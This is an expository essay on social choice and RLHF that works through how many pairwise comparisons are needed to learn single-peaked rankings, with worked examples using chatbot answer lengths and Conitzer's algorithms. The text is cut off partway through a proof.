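# Can assuming single-peaked preferences cut the number of human comparisons needed to train a reward model?

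## What is a single-peaked preference, and what does a reward model learn from comparisons?

A person's preferences over a set of options are single-peaked when the options lie along a line, the person has one favourite, and they like the others less the further they lie from it on either side. Preferences about thermostat settings are usually single-peaked. In social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, assuming single-peaked preferences rules out several well-known voting paradoxes. The assumption also lets a questioner work out what somebody wants with fewer questions.

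A reward model gives numerical scores to an AI chatbot's answers. To build one, developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit the model's scores to those choices. They then train the chatbot further to favour answers with high scores. Collecting human choices is expensive, so a method that needs fewer of them would be useful.

### One peak on one line

Suppose a chatbot has five settings for the length of its answers: terse, short, medium, long and exhaustive. These settings are the alternatives, and m is the number of alternatives (here, five). A ranking lists them from a person's most preferred to least preferred, without ties. A comparison query asks one person which of two alternatives they prefer, such as short or long. An axis is a left-to-right order of the alternatives, here from terse to exhaustive. A person's peak is the alternative they rank first.

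The economist Duncan Black set out single-peakedness in 1948. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) defines a ranking as single-peaked on an axis if, whenever one alternative lies between the peak and another alternative, the person prefers the one in between. This is called ordinal single-peakedness because only the order of alternatives on the axis matters. The rule applies to each side of the peak separately, so it doesn't determine which of two alternatives on opposite sides the person prefers.

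A reader who ranks answer lengths medium, short, long, terse, exhaustive has single-peaked preferences. So does a reader who likes brief answers but dislikes one-liners most of all, and ranks the lengths short, medium, long, exhaustive, terse. A reader who wants either a one-line answer or a full explanation, and ranks them terse, exhaustive, short, long, medium, does not have single-peaked preferences, because with a peak at terse, exhaustive should come last.

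Another test, essentially Kenneth Arrow's version from 1951, doesn't refer to the peak. Given any three alternatives, a person with single-peaked preferences never ranks the one in the middle of the axis last. The terse-or-exhaustive reader ranks medium below both short and long, so a graph of that reader's liking has a valley. Elkind and colleagues prove that the two tests are equivalent and that it is enough to check every three neighbouring alternatives, which for five settings means three checks instead of ten.

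The middle-never-last rule excludes most rankings. If we build a ranking from the bottom up, only terse or exhaustive can come last. Once that one is placed, only the two ends of what remains can come second to last, and so on upwards. This leaves 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 of the 120 possible rankings of five alternatives, so a questioner who knows the axis has far fewer rankings to distinguish.

Whether a ranking is single-peaked depends on the axis. Conitzer (2014) points out in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* that any one ranking is single-peaked on some axis, such as the one that lists the alternatives in the order of the ranking itself. The assumption therefore restricts preferences only if the axis is known beforehand or several people share one. It is often easy to see that a group shares no axis. A single-peaked ranking always puts one of the axis's two ends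 last, so if three different alternatives each come last for somebody, no axis fits them all.

According to *Duncan Black*, Vlek's (2009) lecture slides on the 1948 paper, Black expected to find single-peaked preferences over numerical quantities like the school-leaving age. Elkind and colleagues give the example of income tax, where it would be odd for a politician whose favourite rate is 20% to rank 70% second and 40% third. Conitzer is more doubtful about candidates for office, since voters may also care about likeability, which need not line up with left and right. Preferences over answer length seem likely to be single-peaked, since length is a numerical quantity, but preferences over whole answers seem less likely to be, since answers, like candidates, differ in several ways, including accuracy and tone.

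### Order or distance

A stricter version of the condition uses distances. Preferences are cardinally single-peaked when alternatives and people all have numerical positions on a line, and each person ranks the alternatives by distance from their own position. If the five settings have lengths of 20, 60, 150, 400 and 1,200 words, a reader whose ideal is 100 words ranks short first (40 words off), then medium (50), terse (80), long (300) and exhaustive (1,100). A questioner who knows the lengths only needs to find the reader's ideal length to learn their ranking.

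An ordinal peak need not be symmetric in this way. In Conitzer's example of a vote on a project's budget, one voter wants as much money as possible up to 500 and nothing above it, perhaps because the excess would come out of another project the voter cares about. The voter ranks the budgets 500, 499, 498 and so on down to 0, and only then 501, 502 and upwards. This ranking is ordinally single-peaked because the voter likes budgets less as they move away from 500 on either side. But the voter prefers 0 to 501, even though 0 is five hundred units from the peak and 501 is only one, so the ranking doesn't follow distance from the peak. A reader who wants as much text as fits on a phone screen, and hates scrolling, has similarly lopsided preferences.

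Moving the alternatives along the axis, say by placing 501 very far to the right, can make the distance version fit one person's ranking but may not make it fit two people's. In an example from Conitzer, adapted here to answer lengths, one reader ranks short, medium, long, terse and another ranks medium, short, terse, long. Both rankings are single-peaked on the usual axis. The first reader prefers long to terse and the second prefers terse to long, so the first must be nearer the long end. But the first prefers short to medium and the second prefers medium to short, so the first must also be nearer the terse end, and no choice of positions can satisfy both requirements.

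### What the condition does for majorities

Majority preferences can form a cycle, called a Condorcet cycle after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785. Suppose one reader ranks three settings, from best to worst, as terse, medium, exhaustive; a second ranks them medium, exhaustive, terse; and a third ranks them exhaustive, terse, medium. Two of the three prefer terse to medium, two prefer medium to exhaustive, and two prefer exhaustive to terse, so whichever setting the group picks, a majority prefers another. Each setting is some reader's last choice, so no single axis makes all three readers' preferences single-peaked.

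When an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences on the same axis, majority votes cannot form a cycle. One alternative, called the Condorcet winner, always beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. It is the median peak, meaning the peak of the middle person when people are ordered by their peaks from left to right. The middle person and everyone further right prefer the median peak to any alternative on its left, and together they are more than half of the group. Likewise, the middle person and everyone further left prefer it to any alternative on its right.

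Suppose five readers have their peaks at terse, terse, medium, long and long. Only one reader likes medium best, but it wins a majority vote against each of the other two lengths. The two readers who like terse best help it beat long by three to two, and the two who like long best help it beat terse by the same margin.

Elkind and colleagues add that the majority's ranking of all the alternatives is also single-peaked on the same axis. A reader gains nothing by misreporting their peak, since this can leave the median where it was or push it further from their true peak, but cannot pull it closer. With an even number of people, the result is a little weaker because the two middle peaks and anything between them tie. A more serious limit is that the median result does not extend to alternatives that differ in more than one dimension, as Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) note in *Aggregation and Social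 Choice*.

The winner depends only on people's peaks, so a questioner who wants only the winner can skip most of each person's ranking. Finding the full ranking also takes fewer queries. Conitzer's method needs a number proportional to m, the number of alternatives, while an arbitrary ranking takes on the order of m log m.

### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model.

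Developers collect the comparisons in the second step. The language model receives a prompt, the text a user might send, and generates two or more responses, with some randomness so that they differ. An annotator, a person employed to judge the responses, reads them and picks the better one. In some interfaces, annotators give a graded verdict, from much better to much worse, but developers commonly reduce it to a plain choice before training.

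The reward model is usually itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into a single number r. To connect these numbers with people's choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring response A to response B depend on their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

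The last expression is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. For each comparison the training program computes a loss:

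loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen response leads by two points and rises to 2.13 if the chosen response trails by two points. The program adjusts the reward model's parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss over the whole dataset. Confident mistakes produce the largest losses, so they influence the result most.

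The third step uses the score to train the language model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the objective as the average reward of the model's responses minus a penalty for drifting away from its earlier version. At the exact optimum, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favours higher scores. A one-point lead in score multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response by 2.7 when β is 1 and by 148 when β is 5. A small error in the reward model can therefore cause a large change in what the language model writes.

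Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce any ranking of the responses to a prompt, because the formula doesn't assume an axis or a peak. They can even reproduce the ranking of a reader who prefers both terse and exhaustive responses to anything in between. The formula also doesn't distinguish between annotators. Annotators disagree, but the standard method pools their choices as if they were noisy readings of one shared scale.

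Halpern and colleagues give a theorem that, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give each response any score, this pooling ranks responses by their Borda scores. An alternative's Borda score is its average rate of winning against the other alternatives, taken over all people. The median peak may not have the highest Borda score. For example, suppose three readers rank the settings terse, short, medium, long, exhaustive, from best to worst, and two rank them short, medium, long, exhaustive, terse. All five rankings are single-peaked, terse is the median peak, and a majority prefers terse to every other setting. But if every pair comes up equally often, short wins 85% of its comparisons and terse only 60%, so the reward model gives short the higher score.

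### Why the number of comparisons matters

Lambert puts the price of collecting human comparisons well at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and treats a contract of about $500,000 as one of the smaller ones. A typical contract delivers its data in weekly batches over six weeks, and buyers tend to throw out more of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still settling the instructions. Comparisons work best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one, so a new model tends to need new comparisons. Many teams avoid the expense by using judgements from AI models instead.

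In some fields, such as mathematics, a program can often check whether an answer is right and supply the reward without human judgment. Lambert thinks human preferences are mainly useful for style and for subtler qualities that are hard to quantify, and a preference about answer length is clearly of that kind.

Annotators' patience, as well as money, limits the number of comparisons. Conitzer expects that people will tolerate very few queries, and an annotator comparing two exhaustive answers has to read both. As a result, a small group of people compares a sparse sample of the practically unlimited possible responses to a prompt. Halpern and colleagues stress that the fitted score then has to extend to responses nobody compared, to new prompts, and to users who never took part.

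This differs considerably from the problem Conitzer solves, in which the alternatives are fixed, the answers come from one identified person at a time, and the goal is to learn that person's complete ranking. A reward model is trained on comparisons from a pool of annotators, over newly generated responses to many different prompts, and the goal is a single score that stays accurate on text no annotator has seen. A proposal to apply Conitzer's saving to reward models must specify what is being compared, who makes the comparisons, and what is to be learned from them.

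## How many comparisons does one person's ranking take when the axis is known?

To measure how many comparisons a known axis saves, we need to know how many a ranking takes without one. Finding a person's ranking through comparison queries is the same task as sorting a list using only pairwise comparisons, a problem computer scientists have studied for decades.

### Sorting without an axis

Three alternatives have 6 possible rankings, five have 120, and m have m! (m factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m). Each answer rules out the rankings that disagree with it. Dey and Misra (2016), in *Elicitation for Preferences Single Peaked on Trees*, derive a lower bound by imagining an opponent who has no fixed ranking in mind and always gives whichever answer leaves more rankings possible. Against this opponent, no query eliminates more than half of the remaining rankings, so getting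 from m! rankings down to one takes at least log2(m!) queries. For the five answer lengths, log2(120) is 6.9, so some readers will take at least seven queries.

Standard sorting methods come close to this lower bound. Merge sort, for example, splits the alternatives in half, ranks each half the same way, then merges the two rankings by repeatedly comparing the best remaining alternative from each. For 100 alternatives, the lower bound is 525 queries, and merge sort needs at most 573.

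The bound cannot always be reached. Stober and Weiß (2022), in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*, note that the best methods match it for up to 11 items. They used an exhaustive computer search to prove that 16 items take 46 comparisons, one more than the bound, which disproved a conjecture by Donald Knuth. Such gaps are small, so using log2(m!) as the baseline only slightly understates how many comparisons the axis saves.

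### From the peak outwards

Conitzer's algorithm for a known axis finds the person's peak and then builds the ranking outwards from it.

We can find a reader's peak by comparing neighbouring alternatives on the axis. Suppose a reader prefers 200-word answers to 400-word answers, and no available length lies between the two. The reader's peak can't be 400 words or longer, because 400 would then be nearer to the peak than 200 and the reader would have preferred it. One query about the two middle alternatives therefore eliminates about half of the possible peaks. Repeating this on the remaining half finds the peak among m alternatives in at most ⌈log2 m⌉ queries, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

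The person's second choice must be one of the peak's neighbours on the axis, so one query identifies it. Each later choice is likewise one of the two alternatives bordering those already ranked. When one side runs out, the remaining alternatives follow in axis order and need no more queries.

Suppose answers come in eight lengths, doubling from 25 words to 3,200, and a reader ranks them from best to worst as 200, 100, 400, 50, 800, 1,600, 25, 3,200. The questioner knows the axis but not the ranking.

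| Query | Preferred length | What the questioner learns |
|---|---|---|
| 200 or 400? | 200 | The peak is 200 or shorter |
| 50 or 100? | 100 | The peak is 100 or 200 |
| 100 or 200? | 200 | The peak is 200 |
| 100 or 400? | 100 | 100 is second |
| 50 or 400? | 400 | 400 is third |
| 50 or 800? | 50 | 50 is fourth |
| 25 or 800? | 800 | 800 is fifth |
| 25 or 1,600? | 1,600 | 1,600 is sixth |
| 25 or 3,200? | 25 | 25 is seventh and 3,200 is last |

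This takes nine queries, whereas an arbitrary ranking of eight alternatives needs at least 16. Conitzer proves that the total never exceeds m − 2 + ⌈log2 m⌉. Finding the peak takes at most ⌈log2 m⌉ queries, and each later query places one more alternative, except that the last one needs no query. With eight alternatives the limit is 6 + 3 = 9, so this reader needs the maximum number of queries.

Other readers need far fewer queries. One who likes 25 words best needs only three, because nothing lies to the left of the peak and the ranking follows the axis from left to right. In a six-alternative example from Conitzer's slides, the peak is third from the left and the person prefers both alternatives on its left to everything on its right. The questioner finds the peak in two queries and the rest of the ranking in two more.

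The outward stage is the same as the last step of merge sort. The axis already sorts the alternatives on each side of the peak, so the questioner only needs to merge two ranked lists. A single-peaked ranking therefore takes one round of merging plus the search for the peak, compared with about log2 m rounds for an unrestricted ranking.

### From the ends inwards

Conitzer shows that no method can cut the number of queries to something proportional to log m. If a person's peak is the middle of nine alternatives, the other eight can be paired by how many steps they are from the peak, with the two nearest neighbours forming one pair, the next two another, and so on. A ranking that puts the peak first and then the pairs from nearest to farthest is single-peaked whatever the order within each pair. The orders within the four pairs are independent, and each query reveals at most one of them, so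 at least four queries are necessary. For m alternatives, the same argument gives a minimum of (m − 1)/2.

That argument covers only the single-peaked rankings that peak in the middle and finish each pair before starting the next. Counting all single-peaked rankings gives a tighter bound. The bottom-up reasoning that left 16 rankings for five answer lengths works for any number of alternatives, so exactly 2^(m−1) rankings are single-peaked on a given axis, as Elkind and colleagues also show. With four alternatives, 8 of the 24 rankings are single-peaked, a figure that *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) uses in counting single-peaked elections. With nine there are 256, of which Conitzer's pairs account for only 16. Since an answer may eliminate no more than half of the remaining rankings, the questioner needs at least m − 1 queries.

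That number is also enough. Elkind and colleagues describe a procedure that works from the ends of the axis. Only an end can come last, so the questioner asks which of the two ends the person likes less, puts it last, removes it from the axis and repeats. For the reader with eight lengths, the questions are:

1. 25 or 3,200? The reader likes 3,200 less, so it comes last.
2. 25 or 1,600? 25 comes seventh.
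3. 50 or 1,600? 1,600 comes sixth.
4. 50 or 800? 800 comes fifth.
5. 50 or 400? 50 comes fourth.
6. 100 or 400? 400 comes third.
7. 100 or 200? 100 comes second, which leaves 200 as the peak.

Learning a single-peaked ranking of m alternatives on a known axis takes exactly m − 1 queries in the worst case. This figure follows from the count of possible rankings and the ends-first procedure, and it is slightly stronger than Conitzer's published bounds. If n people share an axis but their rankings are otherwise unrelated, each person has 2^(m−1) possible rankings, so learning everyone's ranking takes n(m − 1) queries in the worst case, even if the questioner switches between people.

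Conitzer's peak-first method can take ⌈log2 m⌉ − 1 more queries than the minimum, which is two more for eight alternatives and six more for 100 (105 instead of 99), but it finds the person's favourite first. The ends-first procedure finds the favourite only with the final query, so if the person stops halfway through, the questioner knows only which alternatives they like least. For most purposes, the peak-first order seems worth a few extra queries.

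### When the alternatives have known positions

Preferences are cardinally single-peaked when a person ranks alternatives by how close they are to the person's own position on a line. Learning such a ranking takes far fewer comparisons if the questioner knows the alternatives' numerical positions, because the only unknown is then the person's position. Someone who prefers one alternative to another must be on the preferred one's side of the midpoint between them, so each answer narrows down that position. Conitzer's method lists the midpoints of all the pairs in order and runs a binary search on that list.

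In Conitzer's example, five alternatives have these positions:

| Alternative | e | c | a | d | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

The person is at 0.52, which the questioner doesn't know. The five alternatives form ten pairs, whose midpoints are 0.22, 0.24, 0.40, 0.44, 0.47, 0.60, 0.62, 0.67, 0.69 and 0.85. The questioner starts near the middle of the list, at 0.47, and asks the person to compare b and e, the pair with that midpoint. The person prefers b, so they are to the right of 0.47. The questioner then asks about a and d, whose midpoint is 0.62. The person prefers a, so they are to the left of 0.62. The only midpoint left between those limits is 0.60, the midpoint of c and d. The person prefers c, so they are between 0.47 and 0.60.

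The questioner doesn't need to find the person's exact position. The order of two alternatives depends only on which side of their midpoint the person is on, and there are no midpoints between 0.47 and 0.60. Anyone in that range ranks the alternatives a, c, d, b, e, so three queries have settled all ten pairwise preferences.

Conitzer proves that the search takes at most 2⌈log2 m⌉ queries. The factor of two arises because the number of midpoints, m(m − 1)/2, grows with the square of m, and squaring a number doubles its logarithm. If no two midpoints coincide, the exact maximum is slightly lower, at log2(m(m − 1)/2 + 1), rounded up. For the five alternatives above, ten midpoints cut the line into 11 stretches, each with its own ranking, so four queries are always enough, although Conitzer's formula allows six.

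Evenly spaced alternatives need even fewer queries, because many pairs share a midpoint and one answer settles all the pairs that share it. A hundred evenly spaced alternatives have only 197 distinct midpoints, so eight queries are enough for a full ranking. Conitzer notes that if each person's position is also known to match some alternative's position, the ordinary search for the peak is enough, because the peak gives the person's exact position.

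A program using this method has to store and sort all the midpoints, of which there are 4,950 for 100 alternatives and about 50 million for 10,000. Conitzer considers this a minor drawback, since people's patience is usually the tighter limit. The assumption about distances is a more serious restriction, because a questioner who relies on midpoints will get some preferences wrong for anyone with a lopsided peak, like the reader who hates scrolling.

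### When only the favourite matters

Without any assumption about a person's preferences, finding their favourite among m alternatives takes m − 1 comparisons. Each comparison can rule out only the alternative that loses, and every alternative except the favourite has to be ruled out. A simple way to do this is to compare the best alternative so far with each remaining one in turn.

When preferences are single-peaked and the axis is known, the first stage of Conitzer's algorithm finds a person's favourite of m alternatives in ⌈log2 m⌉ queries. No method can guarantee fewer, since any alternative might be the favourite and each answer at best halves the possibilities. Finding a reader's favourite among 100 lengths takes seven queries, instead of the 99 needed without single-peakedness. If the reader's preferences are single-peaked, 99 queries are enough to learn the entire ranking.

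This matters for group decisions because the median peak wins every head-to-head majority vote. Dey and Misra find such a winner for n people by searching for each person's peak, which takes a number of queries proportional to n log m. They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor if the questioner finishes with each person before starting the next. A questioner who goes back and forth between people can skip some questions. For example, once more than half of the readers are known to have peaks at 200 words or below, the median must be there too, so readers with peaks above 200 words need no further queries.

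Finding the majority's complete ranking can take many more queries than finding its winner. Conitzer proves that, with an odd number of people n and an even number of alternatives m, finding the ranking can take at least (n + 1)m/4 queries, even if the questioner knows the axis and may question people in any order. Suppose 1,001 readers are choosing among 100 lengths. Finding every reader's peak takes at most 7,007 queries, which is enough to identify the winning length. Finding the majority's ranking of all 100 lengths can take at least 25,050 queries, and finding every reader's ranking can take 99,099.

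### How the saving grows

The table gives worst-case counts for one person. The column for unrestricted rankings shows log2(m!) rounded up, which is a lower bound. Stober and Weiß proved that the true minimum for 16 alternatives is 46. The other columns are exact, and the column for known positions assumes that no two midpoints coincide.

| Alternatives (m) | Any ranking | Single-peaked ranking, axis known | Ranking by distance, positions known | Peak only, axis known |
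|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 19 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 16 | 45 | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| 64 | 296 | 63 | 11 | 6 |
| 100 | 525 | 99 | 13 | 6.64, rounded up to 7 |

With two alternatives, the assumption does not reduce the number of queries, because both possible rankings are single-peaked and the questioner still has to ask which alternative is preferred. With four, a full ranking takes three queries instead of five. The assumption divides the number of queries by 3 for 16 alternatives and by about 5.3 for 100.

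The reduction in comparisons grows slowly because log2(m!) is roughly m(log2 m − 1.44), while the single-peaked count is m − 1. Their ratio is therefore close to log2 m − 1.44, and doubling the number of alternatives adds only about one to it. A tenfold reduction for full rankings would require around 2,800 alternatives. Reductions of that size are easier to get by asking only for the peak or by assuming that the alternatives' positions on the axis are known. With 100 alternatives, finding the peak takes about a fourteenth as many comparisons with the axis as without it, and known positions reduce a full ranking from 525 queries to 13.

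All of these savings rely on adaptive questioning, in which the questioner chooses each question based on earlier answers. If the questioner has to write every question in advance, knowing the axis doesn't reduce the number needed for a full ranking. For example, one reader might rank every length between 50 and 800 words at the top, then 50, then 800, then the rest. Another might have the same ranking with 50 and 800 swapped. Both rankings are single-peaked, and only a direct comparison of 50 with 800 distinguishes them. The same is true of every other pair, so a fixed questionnaire has to include all m(m − 1)/2 of them. For eight lengths, that means 28 questions, compared with seven for an adaptive questioner.

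A fixed questionnaire can still save comparisons if the goal is only to find the peak. It needs just the m − 1 comparisons between neighbours on the axis, since the peak is where the person switches from preferring the longer neighbour to preferring the shorter one. Without the axis, it would again need every pair, because any two alternatives might be the person's top two.

### Average costs and Conitzer's simulations

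Worst-case counts are a poor guide to how many queries a typical person needs, so Conitzer also ran the algorithms on randomly generated preferences. In the ordinal case, each run began with a random axis and a random single-peaked ranking on it. The peak-first method needed fewer queries than a method that uses another person's ranking instead of the axis, and merge sort needed clearly the most. In the cardinal case, Conitzer drew positions for the alternatives and the person uniformly between 0 and 1. The number of queries grew logarithmically with m for the midpoint search, while for the peak-first method it grew in proportion to m and was less predictable.

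Some of that unpredictability is expected, because the peak-first method stops asking questions once one side of the axis runs out, which happens early for a person near an end and late for a person near the middle. Each point on Conitzer's graphs averages only five runs, so a few people near the ends can shift it noticeably.

The way Conitzer drew the rankings also affects the results. In the ordinal simulations, every alternative had the same chance of being the peak. Each later place in the ranking then went, with equal probability, to one of the two alternatives next to those already ranked. *Map of Elections* (2024) calls this the random peak model and contrasts it with a uniform model, which gives every single-peaked ranking the same probability. Walsh's *Generating Single Peaked Votes* (2015) explains how to draw rankings from the uniform model. Half of all single-peaked rankings end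 with the leftmost alternative and half with the rightmost, so a program can fill the places from the bottom up, as in the ends-first procedure, by tossing a coin between the two ends instead of asking a person to compare them.

Walsh points out that Conitzer's model produces more peaks at the ends of the axis than uniform drawing does, and fewer in the middle. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (2023) calculates that, with eight alternatives, 25% of the rankings from Conitzer's model follow the axis from one end to the other, compared with about 1.5% under uniform drawing. The peak-first method finds these rankings in only three queries.

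The following figures are the average numbers of comparisons for eight alternatives, calculated directly from the two models rather than taken from the simulations.

| Method | Average under Conitzer's model | Average under uniform drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Peak first | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| Ends first | 7 | 7 |

Which method needs fewer queries on average thus depends on how people's preferences are distributed. Under Conitzer's model with eight alternatives, the two answers to every peak-first query are equally likely. Each answer therefore gives as much information as a yes-or-no answer can, and no other method has a lower average. The same is true of the ends-first method under uniform drawing. The gap widens on longer axes, where the peak-first method averages roughly m/2 queries under Conitzer's model and close to its worst case under uniform drawing.

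Uniform drawing might be a more realistic model of preferences than Conitzer's, but the evidence is weak. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) examines where voters' favourites lie on the axis in real elections that are single-peaked, or become so after removing some candidates or voters. Its results suggest that uniform drawing might be closer, but they are weak evidence because the paper describes the single-peaked elections it found as degenerate. If uniform drawing is the better guide, no method can average fewer than m − 1 queries per person, so anyone collecting full rankings shouldn't expect a typical person to need fewer queries than the worst case.

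## What if the axis is unknown or people fit it only roughly?

The savings so far depend on the questioner knowing the axis in advance. That is easy when the axis is answer length, since anyone can count words. It is harder with, for example, six draft replies to a complaint that differ in how apologetic they are, because nobody has put the drafts in order. Conitzer adds that people may suspect whoever supplies the order of steering the result, which is another reason to want a method that works without being given the axis.

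### The first person costs the full price

A single ranking fits many axes. Elkind and colleagues show how to build them all by starting with the favourite and adding the other alternatives from best to worst, each at either the left or the right end of the row. For example, the ranking a, b, c, from best to worst, fits the axes a–b–c, b–a–c, c–a–b and c–b–a. Each alternative after the first can go at either end, so a ranking of m alternatives fits 2^(m−1) axes.

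If the axis is unknown, assuming single-peaked preferences doesn't save any queries for the first person. All m! rankings remain possible, so learning the right one is ordinary sorting, which takes 10 queries for six drafts and at least 525 for 100. The first person's answers do narrow down the axis for later people. With six drafts, they leave 32 of the 720 possible axes, or 16 if we count mirror images once.

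If everyone after the first person has the same ranking, the questioner learns nothing more about the axis. Confirming that each of them agrees takes only m − 1 queries, one for each pair of neighbours in the first person's ranking.

### Borrowing one person's ranking

Conitzer's second algorithm uses one person's complete ranking to find another's. In Conitzer's example, retold here with the draft replies, the order from least to most apologetic is e, c, b, f, a, d. The questioner doesn't know this order but does know that the first reader ranks the drafts a, d, f, b, c, e. The questioner must find the second reader's ranking, which is c, e, b, f, a, d.

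The questioner first looks for the second reader's favourite. Binary search needs an axis, so the questioner must compare the best draft so far with each of the others in turn. This takes five queries and finds c.

Next, the questioner works out which drafts lie between the two favourites, a and c. A draft lies between them exactly when each reader prefers it to the other reader's favourite. The first reader prefers d, f and b to c, so the questioner asks the second reader to compare each of these with a. The second reader prefers f and b to a, but not d, so only f and b lie in between. The two favourites are at opposite ends of this stretch of the axis, so the readers must rank the drafts on it in opposite orders. The first reader ranks them a, f, b, c, so the second must rank them c, b, f, a.

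The questioner then adds the remaining drafts, d and e, one at a time in the first reader's order. The second reader prefers a, the lowest draft so far, to d, so d goes to the bottom. The second reader prefers e to d, so e belongs higher up. The questioner compares e with the drafts below the favourite, starting with the highest, b. The second reader prefers e to b, so e is second and the ranking is complete.

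The answer about e and d also shows that they lie on opposite sides of the favourites on the axis, because the readers disagree about these two drafts and neither lies between the favourites. Any draft the first reader ranks below e is therefore also below e for the second reader. If there were more drafts to place, the questioner could start each new search where the last one ended instead of at the top. Those searches can only move down the ranking, so together they take at most m − 1 queries.

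The whole procedure takes at most 4m − 6 queries:

- m − 1 to find the favourite
- m − 2 to find what lies between the favourites
- m − 2 to compare each remaining alternative with the lowest one so far
- m − 1 for the searches down the ranking

The example takes 11 queries, against a limit of 18. If the search for the favourite goes through the drafts alphabetically, two of the 11 repeat earlier questions, so keeping a record of the answers reduces the total to nine. Conitzer's simulations averaged roughly 3m queries without keeping a record, because there can be very many pairs to track. When a human is answering, a record is surely worth the computer memory, so 3m probably slightly overstates the number of queries needed.

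### Where it starts to beat sorting

For short lists, sorting takes fewer than 4m − 6 queries. This guarantee first drops below log2(m!) at 36 alternatives, where it is 138 queries against 138.1, and the average of 3m first does so at 20. Below about 20 alternatives, someone who doesn't know the axis may as well ignore single-peakedness and sort, at least if the only other option is this algorithm.

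A better algorithm might save more comparisons. *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* shows that, given one person's ranking, exactly C(2m − 2, m − 1) second rankings share some axis with it. This binomial coefficient is the number of ways to choose m − 1 things from 2m − 2. As with sorting, its base-2 logarithm, rounded up, is a lower bound on the number of comparisons any method needs.

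The table compares these counts for the second person. The figures come from the formulas, and the 3m column extrapolates from Conitzer's rough average.

| Alternatives (m) | Any ranking, at least | One other ranking known, at least | Conitzer's guarantee (4m − 6) | Conitzer's average (about 3m) | Axis known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 19 | 14 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| 20 | 62 | 36 | 74 | 60 | 19 |
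| 36 | 139 | 67 | 138 | 108 | 35 |
| 100 | 525 | 194 | 394 | 300 | 99 |

With 100 alternatives, the guarantee is about twice the lower bound, so there may be a method that needs far fewer queries. With four or five alternatives, no method can beat sorting in the worst case. One ranking of four alternatives is compatible with 20 of the 24 possible second rankings, and telling 20 rankings apart can take five queries, the same as sorting. With five alternatives, 70 of 120 second rankings are possible, and the worst case is seven queries, again the same as sorting.

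Conitzer's algorithm uses only one known ranking, even when the questioner has already collected several. In the worst case the others would not help, because all the rankings may be identical. But people's rankings usually differ, and the differences can reveal the axis.

### Recovering the axis

*Single-peaked consistency and its complexity* (Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk, 2008) gives a fast way to find an axis that fits a set of complete rankings, or to show that there isn't one. An alternative that somebody ranks last must be at an end of the axis, so the method fills in the axis from the outside, repeatedly looking at which of the unplaced alternatives people rank lowest.

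The two readers' rankings of the draft replies show how this works. The first reader ranks e last and the second ranks d last, so e and d are the ends. Among the other four drafts, the first reader likes c least and the second likes a least, so c and a go next to the ends, one on each side. c can't go next to d, because it would then sit between drafts that the first reader prefers to it. So c goes next to e, and a goes next to d. Of the last two drafts, b has to go next to c, because otherwise it would sit between f and a, which the first reader prefers to it. The only axis that fits both readers is e, c, b, f, a, d, or its mirror image.

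A third reader who shares this axis therefore needs only m − 1 = 5 queries, compared with 10 for the first reader and 9 for the second. The extra queries used to learn the axis don't have to be repeated for later readers who share it.

How quickly the axis can be identified depends on who is asked first. Two people with opposite rankings are enough to identify it. Two people who differ only in the order of their top two alternatives fit the same axes, so the second person's ranking doesn't narrow the choice. Escoffier and colleagues show that the largest number of axes that can fit everyone's rankings falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of distinct rankings. Until only one axis and its mirror image are left, the questioner risks picking an axis that fits everybody so far but not the next person.

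Two people can also be enough to rule out every axis. Suppose one ranks four drafts p, q, r, s from best to worst, and the other ranks them s, q, r, p. Then p and s must be the ends of the axis, because each is ranked last by one person. The first person prefers both p and q to r, so r must be next to s. But the second prefers both s and q to r, so r must be next to p. The simple test of counting last places would not have revealed this conflict, because the rankings have only two different last choices.

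The computation takes a number of steps proportional to m times the number of people, which is negligible compared with the work of collecting human answers. The axis also doesn't need a name, since Escoffier and colleagues suggest that it might be an unknown combination of several criteria.

### Knowing the order but not the distances

When preferences are cardinally single-peaked and the questioner knows every alternative's position, learning one person's ranking of 100 alternatives takes at most 13 queries. Conitzer proves that if the positions are unknown, learning the rankings of n people over an even number m of alternatives can take at least nm/2 queries, even if the questioner knows the axis and roughly where each alternative lies. So the questioner can't always learn the positions from the first few people and then use as few queries for everyone else as known positions would allow.

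The proof puts the alternatives in pairs, each alternative within one unit of −10 or 10 for the first pair, −20 or 20 for the second, and so on. Everyone's position is between −1 and 1, so everyone ranks the first pair above the second and the second above the third. But the order within each pair depends on small differences that the questioner can't see.

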